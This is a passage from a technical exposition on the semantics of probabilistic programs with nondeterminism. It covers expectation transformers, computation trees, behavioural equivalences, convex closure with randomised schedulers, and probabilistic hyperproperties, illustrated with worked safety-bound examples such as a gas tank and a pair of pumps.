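To get an upper bound, we can guess a value and test it once. If substituting the guess into the right-hand side gives a value no larger than the guess, then the guess is at least the least solution. David Park proved this principle, now called Park induction. The guess 0.12 gives max(0.118, 0.092) = 0.118, so 0.12 is a sound bound, though not a tight one. The guess 0.1 gives exactly 0.1 and also passes, while 0.05 gives 0.055 and fails. In a real program the guess is a function of the state and may be hard to find, but testing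 it still takes only one pass through the loop body.

### Why the semantics agree on a single event

The rules never mention sets of distributions, so we still have to show that they give the same worst case as the sets do. For a set S of distributions over final states, let

U_S(f) = sup E_μ(f), taken over all μ in S,

where E_μ(f) is the expected value of f under μ. If f marks the catastrophe, U_S(f) is the worst-case probability over S.

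**Convex closure leaves U unchanged.** A member of the convex closure is a weighted average μ = λ₁μ₁ + … + λₙμₙ of members of S. Expected values average in the same way, so

E_μ(f) = λ₁E_μ₁(f) + … + λₙE_μₙ(f).

An average can't exceed its largest term, and no term exceeds U_S(f), so the added distributions can't raise the supremum. They can't lower it either, because the set still contains all the original members. Adding limits of members leaves the supremum unchanged for the same reason, at least when there are finitely many states.

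**For a sequence, the values of U compose.** Write U_c(f) for the function that gives each starting state s the value of U for c's set at s. Let ν be the pick from c's set, and δ_t the pick from d's set for each state t in which c may end. The expected value of f after both commands is the sum of ν(t)·E_δt(f) over all t. Hold ν fixed for the moment. The picks for different states are independent of each other, so we can maximise each term separately:

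sup Σ ν(t)·E_δt(f) = Σ ν(t)·U_d(f)(t).

If some supremum is not attained, picks within ε of it for every t bring the sum within ε of the right-hand side, because the weights ν(t) add up to at most 1. The right-hand side is the expected value of the function U_d(f) under ν. Taking the supremum over ν as well gives

U_{c; d}(f) = U_c(U_d(f)),

which is the transformer's rule for sequences.

The remaining rules for loop-free programs are easier to check. A probabilistic choice mixes each distribution from one branch's set with each from the other's, so its supremum is the average of the two branches' suprema, weighted by the same probabilities. A nondeterministic choice takes the union of the two sets, and the supremum over a union is the larger of the two suprema. An assignment has one possible result, and an if-statement uses the set of the branch its condition selects. Therefore T_c(f) =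 U_c(f) for every loop-free program, by induction on program structure.

The derivation also covers indexed valuations, where the scheduler picks once for each path, so two paths to the same state t can have different continuations. But the greatest value available at t is U_d(f)(t) after either path, so using different continuations cannot increase the maximum. Plain sets, convex sets, indexed valuations and transformers therefore give the same worst-case probability for any single event.

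Under the failed semantics of plain sets, the two ways of bracketing the program in each of Varacca and Winskel's examples gave different sets with the same largest probability. The largest probabilities had to match because expectation transformers are applied one after another, so both bracketings of a program that runs c, d and e in order give U_c(U_d(U_e(f))).

We could maximise the terms separately only because the scheduler can see the state and act differently in different states. A scheduler with access to the whole past can always see the state. If the adversary in the coin example moves second but can't see the coin, the true worst case is ½, while the transformer still gives 1, which is a sound bound but no longer a tight one.

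### What a transformer determines

If S is a closed convex set, the values U_S(f) for all functions f determine it. A distribution μ belongs to S exactly when E_μ(f) ≤ U_S(f) for every f. Each inequality defines a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and a closed convex set is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it.

The transformer doesn't capture any distinction finer than the closed convex set of output distributions. The two bracketings of flip, reset and choose gave different plain sets, and the convex semantics gave a third set. For all three, U(f) is the larger of f's values at X = 0 and X = 1. The transformer therefore can't distinguish a scheduler that could flip coins from one that couldn't. It is also the same for a program that flips a coin and ignores the result as for one that never flips it, although their indexed valuations differ.

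A calculation for one event gives less information than the full transformer because it fixes only one of the flat boundaries. To show that x = y has probability exactly ½ when the guess comes first, we must run the rules twice, once with maxima and once with minima. Zilberstein and colleagues designed their logic partly for this reason. A single specification in the logic can describe a whole distribution of outcomes, and they use it to prove that a protocol produces fair coin flips from a coin whose bias an adversary keeps changing.

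Not every function that turns values on final states into values on initial states comes from a program. The conditions that a genuine transformer must meet go by the name of healthiness conditions. Keimel and Plotkin prove that the maximising transformers are exactly those that satisfy the following conditions, together with a continuity condition about limits:

- U(r·f) = r·U(f) for every number r ≥ 0;
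- U(f + g) ≤ U(f) + U(g);
- U(1) ≤ 1, where 1 is the function with value 1 everywhere.

The last condition has an inequality because their sets may include distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1. The missing probability is the chance that a run never ends.

The second condition, together with the first, makes U sublinear. The second condition is an inequality because the worst scheduler for f may differ from the worst scheduler for g. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the scheduler sets the pair (x, y) to either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The greatest expected values of x and y are both 1, but x + y always equals 1. If x = 1 and y = 1 represent two kinds of accident, adding the separate bounds gives 2, although the total expected number of accidents is 1. The sum of separate bounds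 is always sound for the combined risk, but it may be very loose.

For the minimising transformers, written L, the second inequality reverses to give L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g). Keimel and Plotkin call this superlinearity. Their third condition becomes L(f + 1) ≤ L(f) + 1, so adding 1 to every outcome raises the least expected value by at most 1, and by exactly 1 if every run ends. *Healthiness from Duality* (2016) derives a slight variant, with an equality in the corresponding place, from a general account of program semantics.

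The first such characterisation came from Oxford in the 1990s. In *Probabilistic predicate transformers*, Morgan, McIver and colleagues (1995) connected Claire Jones's construction, based on functions on states, to Jifeng He's, based on relations between states and distributions. The later journal article of the same name, by Morgan, McIver and Seidel, uses this connection to characterise the transformers that belong to "real" probabilistic programs. The basic theory covered demonic (minimising) choice on finite state spaces. McIver and Morgan extended it in *Demonic, angelic and unbounded probabilistic choices in sequential programs* to angelic choice, which a bound on harm needs, and to choices among infinitely many options.

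The terminology can mislead anyone who compares these works. *Theory Transformers* (Cock, 2014), part of a formalisation of pGCL in the proof assistant Isabelle, follows the Oxford tradition and uses "sublinearity" for demonic programs and "superlinearity" for angelic ones. Keimel and Plotkin use the two words the other way round.

Researchers in imprecise probability defined the same functions using betting prices. Peter Walley's theory considers a person offered a gamble, which is an uncertain payment f. The lower prevision of f is the highest price the person would pay for it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price they would sell it for. If the person's prices are coherent, which roughly means they don't contradict each other, the two previsions are the least and greatest expected values of f over some credal set. These are the L and U of this section, and the upper probability of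 a catastrophe is the upper prevision of a gamble that pays 1 if it happens.

Keimel and Plotkin point out that one of their conditions also appears among Walley's requirements for coherence:

L(f + g) ≤ L(f) + U(g) ≤ U(f + g).

The inequality ensures that L and U describe the same set. If every run ends, and f marks the safe outcomes and g the catastrophic ones, then both ends of the inequality equal 1, which gives the earlier rule L(f) = 1 − U(g).

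### Agreement with step-by-step execution

The derivation above left out loops and compared the transformers with other mathematical semantics, not with a running program. The standard model of a running program with both kinds of choice is a Markov decision process. In each state, a scheduler picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. Some states also carry a reward, and the scheduler's choices affect the expected total reward.

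A pGCL program becomes such a process when each state records the values of the variables and the part of the program still to run. Only a nondeterministic command gives a state more than one action. If the reward is 1 for ending in a catastrophic state and 0 otherwise, the expected reward under a scheduler is the probability of catastrophe under that scheduler.

*Operational versus weakest pre-expectation semantics for the probabilistic guarded command language*, by Gretz, Katoen and McIver, proved that the transformer's value equals the expected reward in this process. Gretz (2015) developed the result in a doctoral thesis. *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (2015) extended it to programs that condition on evidence, but excluded those with nondeterministic choice because the backward rules fail when a program combines the two.

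The original theorem required f to have an upper limit. Probabilities have one, but a measure of damage or running time may not, and even a program that ends with probability 1 can have an infinite expected running time. Batz and colleagues removed this restriction by proving that the minimising and maximising transformers equal the least and greatest expected rewards, including infinite values, over all deterministic schedulers whose choices can depend on the whole history.

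The proof shows that two ways of handling choices give the same value. A scheduler in the decision process is a complete plan, fixed before the run begins, whereas the transformer resolves each choice when the backward calculation reaches it. The proof connects them through the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of its possible successors. The greatest expected reward is the least solution of this equation. The transformer's values also solve it, so they are at least as large as the greatest expected reward. Induction on the program's structure gives the opposite inequality, with Park induction for the loops.

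For a finite process, model checkers such as Storm can calculate these values automatically. Programs whose variables have no upper limit usually produce infinite processes, which a tool can't explore state by state. The backward rules still apply to these processes because the rules use formulas that cover infinitely many states at once.

Batz and colleagues also show that some scheduler always attains the least expected reward, and that it needs no memory of how the run reached its current state. There may be no scheduler that attains the greatest expected reward, because waiting longer can always increase the reward while waiting forever yields none, as in Varacca's gambling example. If a program's runs always end, a scheduler that minimises the probability of safety also maximises the probability of catastrophe, so the result about minima guarantees that a worst scheduler exists.

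In 2024 it was still unknown whether schedulers without memory always come arbitrarily close to the greatest expected reward when values can be infinite. Verscht and colleagues settled the question for pGCL programs in 2026 by proving that the maximising transformer equals the supremum over programs in which fixed tests on the current state replace every nondeterministic choice. The worst-case expected value of a single quantity is therefore the same whether the adversary remembers the whole run or sees only the current state and the position in the program.

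The main result concerns several quantities at once. For example, a robot has to travel five units. In each step it can move two units with a 30% risk of failure, or one unit with a 5% risk. The greatest probability of reaching the goal is about 0.86, and the greatest expected time left, from a budget of five, is about 2.8, but no strategy achieves both. The strategy that maximizes the probability of reaching the goal leaves about 1.3 units of time, and the one that maximizes the expected time left reaches the goal with probability 0.49.

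Verscht and colleagues' transformer works backwards with sets of such pairs instead of single numbers. They prove that it gives exactly the combinations that strategies can achieve or approach, even in infinite decision processes, and they checked all their theorems in the proof assistant Lean. The ordinary transformer can also recover this set. For each choice of weights, it computes the greatest weighted sum of the two quantities over the set. This maximum fixes one flat boundary of the set, and the boundaries for all weights together determine the set.

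## What do trees record that sets of final outcomes lose?

Convex sets, indexed valuations and expectation transformers all describe a program by the states in which it can end. Many safety questions are about what happens before then. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas and then shuts down normally, its final state can be the same as after a safe shift. A computation tree records the whole run, including the release.

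### The tree and the automaton behind it

Each inner node of a computation tree is either random or nondeterministic and has one branch for each option. The branches of a random node carry probabilities, and the leaves are final states. A run is a path from the root that either ends at a leaf or goes on forever. If a scheduler resolves every nondeterministic choice and we keep only the probability and final state of each path, the result is an indexed valuation.

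Trees can be infinite, so modellers usually write down a probabilistic automaton, which has a state for each situation the system can be in and transitions between them. Hans Hansson's Uppsala thesis of 1991, published as *Time and probability in formal design of distributed systems* (1994), used a version in which nondeterministic and random states alternate. Segala and Lynch (1995), in *Probabilistic simulations for probabilistic processes*, used only one kind of state. Their automata are essentially Markov decision processes, with one transition for each of the scheduler's options.

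To unfold an automaton into a tree, we draw a new node every time a run reaches a state, even if the run has visited that state before. An automaton with one state and a loop therefore unfolds into an infinite tree.

### Working backwards through a tree

Suppose the pressure in a tank is high at the start of a shift with probability 0.1. If it is high, the operator can vent the tank, which releases gas with probability 0.2, or cool it, which releases gas with probability 0.05. If the pressure is normal, the operator can end the shift early or keep the plant running. If the plant keeps running, the pressure rises later with probability 0.1, and the operator then faces the same choice between venting and cooling. Every run ends with the tank empty and the plant off.

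We find the worst-case probability of a release by applying the averages and maxima of the transformer rules from the bottom of the tree up.

| Node | Kind | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure later in the shift | Nondeterministic | max(0.2, 0.05) | 0.2 |
| Plant kept running | Random | 0.1·0.2 + 0.9·0 | 0.02 |
| Normal pressure at the start | Nondeterministic | max(0, 0.02) | 0.02 |
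| High pressure at the start | Nondeterministic | max(0.2, 0.05) | 0.2 |
| Start of the shift | Random | 0.1·0.2 + 0.9·0.02 | 0.038 |

This method, called backward induction, gives a worst case of 0.038. Taking the smaller value at each nondeterministic node gives a best case of 0.005.

Lopez and Simpson (2018), in *Basic Operational Preorders for Algebraic Effects in General*, define a scheduler as a function that assigns an option to every path from the root. Deleting the branches it doesn't pick leaves a purely random tree. The tank's tree has three nondeterministic nodes with two options each, so it has eight schedulers. The automaton has a single state for high pressure, but the tree has two nodes for it, and a scheduler can choose a different option at each. If the scheduler vents early in the shift and cools later, the probability of a release is 0.1·0.2 + 0.9·0.1·0.05 = 0.0245. Canetti,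 Cheung and colleagues note in *Task-Structured Probabilistic I/O Automata* that schedulers with such perfect information are the traditional choice for these automata.

### Events in the middle of a run

Every run of the plant ends in the same state, so a set of distributions over final states contains only the distribution that gives that state probability 1. We can't recover 0.038 from that set.

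Storing each event in the final state doesn't always help, because the order of events can matter. Suppose a shutdown seals the building, so a gas release is catastrophic before the shutdown but harmless after it. Either way, the run ends with the plant off and the gas released. In a tree, we can give the value 1 to every node where gas escapes from a running plant, whatever comes below it, and then work backwards as before.

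We can also rewrite the program so that its final states contain the answer. We can either stop each run at the release or the shutdown, whichever comes first, or add a flag that the program sets if gas escapes while the plant is running. Neither change affects the probability of the event, because nothing that happens later can undo it. The rules for sets and transformers then apply unchanged.

Deadlines need a counter, and the machine with a slow and a fast mode shows why. Over an unlimited run, its worst scheduler always picks the slow mode. If we ask about catastrophe within ten rounds, always picking the slow mode gives

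0.1·(1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.065,

and always picking the fast mode gives about 0.050. But the worst case within ten rounds, as the earlier calculation showed, is about 0.071. The scheduler that reaches this value picks the slow mode for seven rounds and the fast mode for the last three, when there is little time left to benefit from keeping the machine running.

An analyst who considered only schedulers whose choices depend only on the machine's state would therefore report 0.065, which is not a sound bound. This doesn't contradict Verscht and colleagues' theorem that such schedulers suffice for the worst case of a single quantity, because the theorem concerns quantities that depend on the final state. If the state includes the number of rounds so far, the theorem applies, because the scheduler's choices can then depend on how close the deadline is.

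The rewriting makes the model larger. A flag can double the number of states, and a counter from zero to ten can multiply it by eleven. Model checkers can do the rewriting automatically for a large class of properties by running a small automaton in step with the model. The modeller still has to choose the property before the calculation, which isn't necessary with a tree.

### When are two trees equal?

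Because trees record every detail of a program's choices, a program that flips a coin and ignores the result has a different tree from one that never flips it. Listing the same two options in the opposite order also changes the tree. To replace one model with a simpler one, we need a rule for when two different trees count as equal.

A tempting rule is that two trees are equal if every set of final states has the same greatest and the same smallest probability in both. Lopez and Simpson show that this rule fails when the programs are part of a larger one. Their example has three possible outcomes, 1, 2 and 3:

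- In program A, the scheduler picks either outcome 3 or a fair coin flip between 1 and 2.
- In program B, the fair coin comes first. The scheduler then picks between 1 and 3 after one result, and between 2 and 3 after the other.

The two programs have the same bounds for every set of outcomes. For instance, the probability of ending in 1 or 3 ranges from 1/2 to 1 in both. Now suppose that a further command leads to catastrophe with probability 1/8 after outcome 1, 1 after outcome 2, and 1/4 after outcome 3. In A, the probability of catastrophe is 1/4 if the scheduler chooses outcome 3 and (1/8 + 1)/2 = 9/16 if it chooses the coin, so the worst case is 9/16. In B, the scheduler can pick 3 instead of 1 after the first result and 2 instead of 3 after the second, which gives (1/4 + 1)/2 = 5/8. An analyst who replaced B with A because all their bounds agreed would therefore get an unsound bound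 for the longer program.

The rule works if we compare expected values instead of probabilities. Lopez and Simpson place a tree t below a tree t′ if, for every way of assigning non-negative numbers to the final states, the greatest expected value for t is at most that for t′. They count two trees as equal if each is below the other. For bad outcomes, a lower tree is at least as safe in every larger program. A second version uses the smallest expected values.

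Lopez and Simpson prove that two other definitions give the same order. One compares the convex sets of distributions that the trees produce, and the other starts from axioms, including the idempotence and distributivity laws that led to convex sets. The agreement of all three definitions is good evidence that convex sets contain the right information about final states. The proof covers choices between finitely many options. It relies on a condition about limits that can fail when a demonic scheduler chooses among infinitely many options, a case they leave open.

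However, this notion of equality discards most of the extra information that trees record. A tree with a coin flip whose result is ignored equals the same tree without the flip, so two trees can be equal even though one reaches a catastrophe a step later. A bound on the probability of catastrophe within ten steps therefore needs a finer notion of equality.

### How the comparison depends on schedulers

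Researchers who study interacting processes label each transition with an action and compare the sequences of actions, called traces, that two processes can perform. This preserves order and the number of steps. Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti (2013), in *The Spectrum of Strong Behavioral Equivalences for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes*, sort the many proposed equivalences by how they treat schedulers:

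- **Full matching.** For each scheduler of one process, some scheduler of the other gives the same probability to every event at once.
- **Partial matching.** Each event has its own comparison, so different schedulers of the second process may match the same scheduler of the first on different events.
- **Extreme values.** Only the greatest and smallest probability of each event have to agree.

Suppose one process's scheduler can make the probability of an accident 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, while another's can make it only 0.1 or 0.3. Both processes have the same minimum and maximum. Partial matching fails if schedulers must be deterministic, because no scheduler of the second process gives 0.2. It succeeds if they can randomise, since choosing between 0.1 and 0.3 with a fair coin gives 0.2.

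*A Companion of "Relating Strong Behavioral Equivalences for Processes with Nondeterminism and Probabilities"* (2013) examines 38 equivalences under deterministic and randomised schedulers, assuming that each state has only finitely many transitions with the same label. Under randomised schedulers, partial matching coincides with the comparison of extreme values, because a scheduler can match any probability p between two achievable values p′ < p″ by choosing the option that gives p′ with probability (p″ − p)/(p″ − p′) and the option that gives p″ otherwise. Full matching remains stricter than both. The equivalences based on extreme values are the same under both kinds of scheduler, so an analyst who needs only bounds doesn't have to decide whether the adversary is deterministic or randomised.

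In *The Theory of Traces for Systems with Nondeterminism and Probability*, Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli (2018) start from convex sets and reach a compatible result. They calculate the greatest probability of each trace by taking maxima over nondeterministic choices and averages over probabilistic ones. Two processes agree on all these values exactly when they agree on the greatest values over randomised schedulers.

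Two processes can give each trace the same maximum and minimum probability and still have different safety bounds, because a catastrophe usually corresponds to many traces. Suppose traces x and y lead to an accident, while z and w are safe. In the first process, the scheduler chooses one of two fair coin flips, the first producing x or z and the second producing y or w. In the second process, one flip produces x or y and the other produces z or w. Each trace has a maximum probability of 1/2 and a minimum of 0 in both processes, but the worst-case probability of an accident is 1/2 in the first process and 1 in the second.

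Comparing processes one step at a time has a similar weakness. Roughly, two states are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other and the states they reach are also bisimilar. Bernardo and colleagues give two processes that are bisimilar under partial matching, yet the greatest probability of performing actions a, b and c in order is 0.68 in one and 0.61 in the other. As in Lopez and Simpson's example, the processes agree on the probability of every set of next states, but finding the worst scheduler requires weighting those states by the risk that follows each one.

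Testing equivalence is better suited to safety bounds. A second process, the test, runs in step with the first and signals success when a certain behaviour occurs. Two processes are equivalent if they have the same greatest and smallest probabilities of success for every finite test. A test that signals success after either x or y distinguishes the two processes above, and serves the same purpose as the flag in the rewritten program. The result about schedulers also covers this equivalence, and Segala and Lynch's bisimilarity, which uses full matching, implies it. An analyst can therefore replace a model with one that is bisimilar in their sense without changing its bound for any catastrophe that a finite test can detect.

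### Trees in proof assistants

Some proof assistants can work with trees directly. Interaction trees, developed for Coq, represent a program as a possibly infinite tree of its exchanges with the environment. *Choice Trees* (2022) added nodes for nondeterministic branching and used them to model threads that take turns. *Structural Temporal Logic for Mechanized Program Verification* (2024) provides a logic on similar trees for properties of whole runs, and *Compositional Temporal Specifications for Interaction Trees* (2026) builds temporal specifications on choice trees.

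The nondeterministic nodes in these trees have no probabilities. The 2024 paper models a coin flip as a nondeterministic choice between heads and tails. A proof that a catastrophe never happens remains valid in this model because it covers every result of the coin, but numerical bounds can become much looser. If the adversary in the coin-guessing program guesses first, the bound rises from 1/2 to 1 because the scheduler also controls the coin.

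*An Algebraic Perspective on Operational Semantics* (Bond and New, 2026) reduces programs to trees of operations and derives the rules for running them from the same equations that define their meaning. Its examples include probabilistic choice, state, errors and output, but no choices by a scheduler.

### Threads in an unknown order

The tree of a concurrent program must include every order in which the scheduler can run the threads, and two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

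Concurrency is another reason to keep intermediate states, even if the safety question is only about the end of the run. Suppose a gas valve starts closed. One thread opens it and closes it again, and another does nothing. Each thread leaves the valve closed when it runs alone, so a semantics based on final outcomes gives both the same meaning. But if a parallel thread may light a burner at any time, only the thread that opens the valve can cause an explosion.

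*Denotational Semantics for Probabilistic and Concurrent Programs*, by Zilberstein, Gorla and Silva, represents a program by its actions and only the ordering constraints the program imposes on them. Each action also has a formula that specifies which test results lead to it. If the two threads of ten steps contain no tests, this representation needs about twenty nodes for them.

The semantics calculates the possible outcomes by a procedure called linearisation. The scheduler repeatedly picks any action whose predecessors have all run, and if the action is a test, its result determines which later actions remain. When no actions are left, the procedure gives a convex set of distributions over final states. Linearisation has to come last because this set no longer contains the information needed to add another thread.

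In one of the paper's examples, a program flips a fair coin and then runs two threads. The first sets y to 0 or 1 depending on the coin, and the second sets y to 2. The scheduler can give y = 2 any probability from 0 to 1 by deciding which thread writes last. It can't raise the probability of y = 0 above 1/2, because the first thread writes 0 for only one of the coin's two results.

An older method uses a separate structure for each combination of test results. In this example, each structure covers only one result of the coin flip, with probability 1/2, and the semantics treats the remaining probability of 1/2 as unknown behaviour. The outcome y = 3 could then have probability 1/2, even though the program can't produce it. Zilberstein, Gorla and Silva see no clear way to remove these false outcomes afterwards, so they keep both results in one structure.

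Their semantics is the first to cover chance, threads and unbounded loops together. For programs without parallel threads, it gives the same convex sets as the existing semantics, so the bounds for those programs don't change. Linearisation returns only final states, so checking whether an event happened during the run again requires a flag. A thread has to check that the plant is running and set the flag in the same indivisible action as the release. Otherwise the scheduler could let another thread shut the plant down in between, and the flag would not record a catastrophe.

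## Does convex closure let the adversary flip coins, and does that raise the bound?

Convex closure adds every weighted average of the distributions already in a program's set. A scheduler that flips a coin to decide between two plans produces such an average, so closure does let the adversary flip coins. Varacca and Winskel's adequacy theorem confirms this by pairing the convex sets with randomised schedulers. As the section on expectation transformers showed, coin flips can't raise the worst-case probability of a single event. They can matter when a requirement is not linear in the probabilities, as with limits on variance and some definitions of secrecy.

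### Why a coin can't beat the best fixed plan

Zilberstein and colleagues define nondeterministic choice as a coin flip between two options, with the scheduler picking the coin's bias p. When p is 0 or 1, the scheduler chooses an option outright.

In the coin-guessing program with the flip first, a randomised scheduler guesses true with probability a if the coin shows true and with probability b if it shows false. It could make all its random picks before the run and then follow the resulting deterministic plan.

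| Plan | Probability of drawing this plan | Probability that x = y |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | ab | 1/2 |
| Always false | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| Copy x | a(1 − b) | 1 |
| Opposite of x | (1 − a)b | 0 |

The overall probability that x = y is the weighted average

ab/2 + (1 − a)(1 − b)/2 + a(1 − b) = a/2 + (1 − b)/2,

which is the formula from the first section. An average can't exceed its largest term, so no choice of a and b beats copying x, which needs no coin.

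The same reasoning covers the difference between two probabilities, which is also an expected value. One example is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin, which flips the coin twice, returns the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. If the bias is constant, the output is exactly fair. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) lets an adversary set the bias of every flip, so that each gives 0 with a probability between 0.59 and 0.61. The model contains only a choice between the two extreme biases, and the scheduler randomises between them to get the values in between.

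Their tool verifies that the probabilities of the two outputs never differ by more than 0.05. In the exact worst case, which we can find by hand, the adversary sets the probability of 0 to 0.61 for the first flip of each pair and 0.59 for the second. A pair is then 0, 1 with probability 0.61·0.41 = 0.2501 and 1, 0 with probability 0.39·0.59 = 0.2301. The output is 0 with probability 0.2501/0.4802, or about 0.521, and the gap between the two outputs is about 0.042. This worst-case scheduler doesn't randomise, although the model needs randomised schedulers to cover every bias in the interval.

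### A rule that holds for each choice and fails for the mixture

A requirement on a program's outcome defines a set of acceptable distributions. If that set is convex, every weighted average of acceptable distributions is also acceptable, so convex closure doesn't affect whether a program meets the requirement. If the set isn't convex, some two acceptable distributions have an unacceptable weighted average. A program whose scheduler chooses between those two meets the requirement without closure but violates it with closure.

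Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, and an attacker tampers with one of them before each run. The tampered pump fails with probability 0.4, and the other never fails. Let harm 1 be a failure of pump 1 and harm 2 a failure of pump 2. The safety rule is "P(harm 1) is at most 0.1 or P(harm 2) is at most 0.1", so that the operators have at least one reliable pump.

| Quantity | Always pump 1 | Always pump 2 | Fair coin |
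|---|---|---|---|
| P(harm 1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| P(harm 2) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| P(both in the same run) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule holds for each fixed target and fails for the fair coin. If the attacker picks pump 1 with probability p, the two probabilities are 0.4p and 0.4(1 − p), so the rule fails for every p strictly between 0.25 and 0.75.

Whether this is a real danger depends on what the operators can do. Suppose they learn the attacker's habits but must commit to one pump before each run. They are safe from an attacker with a fixed target, but against the coin-flipping attacker either pump fails with probability 0.2. If they can switch pumps during a run, only a failure of both pumps matters. That is a single event with probability 0 under every scheduler, so closure can't change its bound. An analyst who finds an "or" between two probabilities should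 first check whether the requirement was about one event.

Such an "or" can be hard to spot. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* that "these two probabilities differ by more than ε" contains one, because either probability may be the larger. In the pump example, the failure probabilities differ by 0.4 for each fixed target and by 0 for the fair coin.

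### Why Demonic Outcome Logic leaves out "or"

Zilberstein and colleagues designed the assertions of their logic to avoid this problem. An assertion describes one distribution over final states, and a program meets it only if every distribution in the program's convex set does. Apart from two trivial assertions that hold always and never, there are four forms:

- ⌈P⌉ means that the final state satisfies P with probability 1.
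- φ ∧ ψ means that the distribution satisfies both φ and ψ.
- φ ⊕p ψ means that the distribution is a mixture, with weight p on a distribution that satisfies φ and weight 1 − p on one that satisfies ψ.
- φ & ψ means the same for some p from 0 to 1.

The condition P may contain "or", because it describes a single state. But there is no "or" between assertions about distributions.

These forms can express ordinary bounds. For runs that end, "P(harm 1) is at most 0.1" becomes ⌈pump 1 works⌉ ⊕0.9 ⌈true⌉, which means that at least 0.9 of the probability lies on states where pump 1 works and the rest can lie anywhere. Joining two such assertions with ∧ bounds both harms.

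The logic depends on idempotence, which here means that φ & φ implies φ. In the coin-guessing program where the guess comes first, x = y has probability 1/2 whether the adversary guesses true or false. We need idempotence to conclude that x = y has probability 1/2 for the whole program. Several of the logic's proof rules also rely on idempotence, including the rule for nondeterministic choice.

Idempotence holds for φ exactly when the distributions that satisfy φ form a convex set. All four forms above preserve convexity, but "or" does not. Let φ be "x is certainly 1, or x is certainly 2", and take a distribution in which x is 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 each. Each half satisfies φ, so the whole distribution satisfies φ ⊕½ φ and therefore φ & φ. But the whole distribution doesn't satisfy φ, because neither value is certain. "There is a value v such that x is certainly v" fails for the same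 reason, so Zilberstein and colleagues exclude existential quantifiers as well.

They don't consider this a severe restriction in practice. One can use & to join the assertions ⌈x = v⌉ for every v in a finite set, which expresses that x takes some value in that set. The combined assertion holds even if some of the values have probability 0, and it can't express that x is a fixed constant whose value nobody knows. The restriction matters little to someone who wants an upper bound on catastrophe, but the pump rule can't be translated into the logic.

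### Variance

Let X be 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, and suppose the scheduler chooses X. If q is the probability that X = 1, the variance of X is q(1 − q). This is 0 for each pure choice, because X is then certain, and 1/4 for a fair coin. Convex closure therefore raises the largest possible variance from 0 to 1/4. An insurer who held reserves equal to one standard deviation would hold nothing without closure and half the full loss with it.

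Convex closure affects only upper bounds on variance. It can't lower the smallest possible variance, because the variance of a mixture is never less than the average variance of its components.

The answer of 0 can also change if the program first flips a fair coin and erases the result, as in Varacca and Winskel's example of flip, reset and choose. A deterministic scheduler with full memory can then set X to the erased result, which gives a variance of 1/4. With deterministic schedulers, deleting this apparently irrelevant flip from the model therefore lowers the worst-case variance from 1/4 to 0. With convex closure, the worst-case variance is 1/4 whether or not the model includes the flip.

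### Requirements that compare several runs

Secrecy is a hyperproperty, a requirement on how runs relate to each other, since no single run can show that an output would have been different under another secret. In *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026) formalise one version of secrecy for systems without nondeterministic choice. It requires that, given the public inputs and outputs so far, learning the secret inputs does not change the probability of the next public output.

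With nondeterministic choices, secrecy can depend on the scheduler. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a secret number h and a public variable l. The distribution of l reveals whether h is positive if the scheduler always takes one action, but reveals nothing if it always takes the other. The paper's logic therefore lets the analyst require secrecy for all schedulers or for at least one. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) introduces a similar logic, which can also restrict the comparison to schedulers that make the same public choices.

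Letting the scheduler flip coins can change whether a system meets a requirement that multiplies the probabilities of separate runs. Suppose a scheduler that can't see the secret sets a public bit to 0 or 1, and a strict rule requires two independent runs with different secrets to always show the same bit. The rule holds if the scheduler always picks 0 or always picks 1. But if it picks 1 with probability q, the two bits differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 1/2 for a fair coin, so the rule fails even though the bit reveals nothing about the secret. A weaker rule, that the bit must have the same distribution for both secrets, holds for every q.

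Sometimes the scheduler is a controller that the designer chooses, and randomisation can then help the defender. *Deductive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Andriushchenko, Bartocci and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that must have the same probability of success from two starting points, so that an observer who sees the success rate can't infer where it started. Suppose the only two plans from one starting point succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and every plan from the other succeeds with probability 0.7. No deterministic controller meets the requirement, but one that flips a fair coin between the first two plans does.

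Such a coin may also require memory. In another example by Ábrahám and colleagues, a scheduler can either wait or move to a target state at each step, and it has to reach the target with probability exactly 1/2. A deterministic scheduler reaches it with probability 0 or 1. A randomised scheduler without memory also fails, because with any positive chance of moving at each step, it eventually reaches the target with probability 1. The scheduler has to flip a fair coin once and remember the result.

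Ábrahám and colleagues prove that checking their logic is undecidable if schedulers can use both randomisation and memory. They therefore built their tool for deterministic schedulers without memory, for which the problem is decidable. Andriushchenko and colleagues make the same restriction, but find such schedulers too weak for some of their problems, so they add memory to the model. If a tool of this kind finds no scheduler that leaks a secret, an attacker who can use memory or flip coins may still extract it.

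Gerlach and colleagues avoid undecidability by allowing only comparisons between weighted sums of probabilities. To satisfy a single inequality, a scheduler sometimes needs memory but never needs to flip coins. An equality can require coin flips, but it is easier to check when they are allowed. A scheduler can then reach every value between the minimum and maximum by choosing randomly at the start between a plan that achieves each, so the check only requires calculating those two values.

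If the scheduler has no coins or memory, even deciding whether it can make two targets equally likely is NP-hard. Gerlach and colleagues show this with a model built from a network of n nodes. Each move through the network halves the probability of reaching the first target, while the second target always has probability 1/2ⁿ. The two are equal only if the scheduler's route visits exactly n nodes. A deterministic scheduler without memory loops forever if it revisits a node, so the route must visit every node exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard.

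### Where the added distributions could come from

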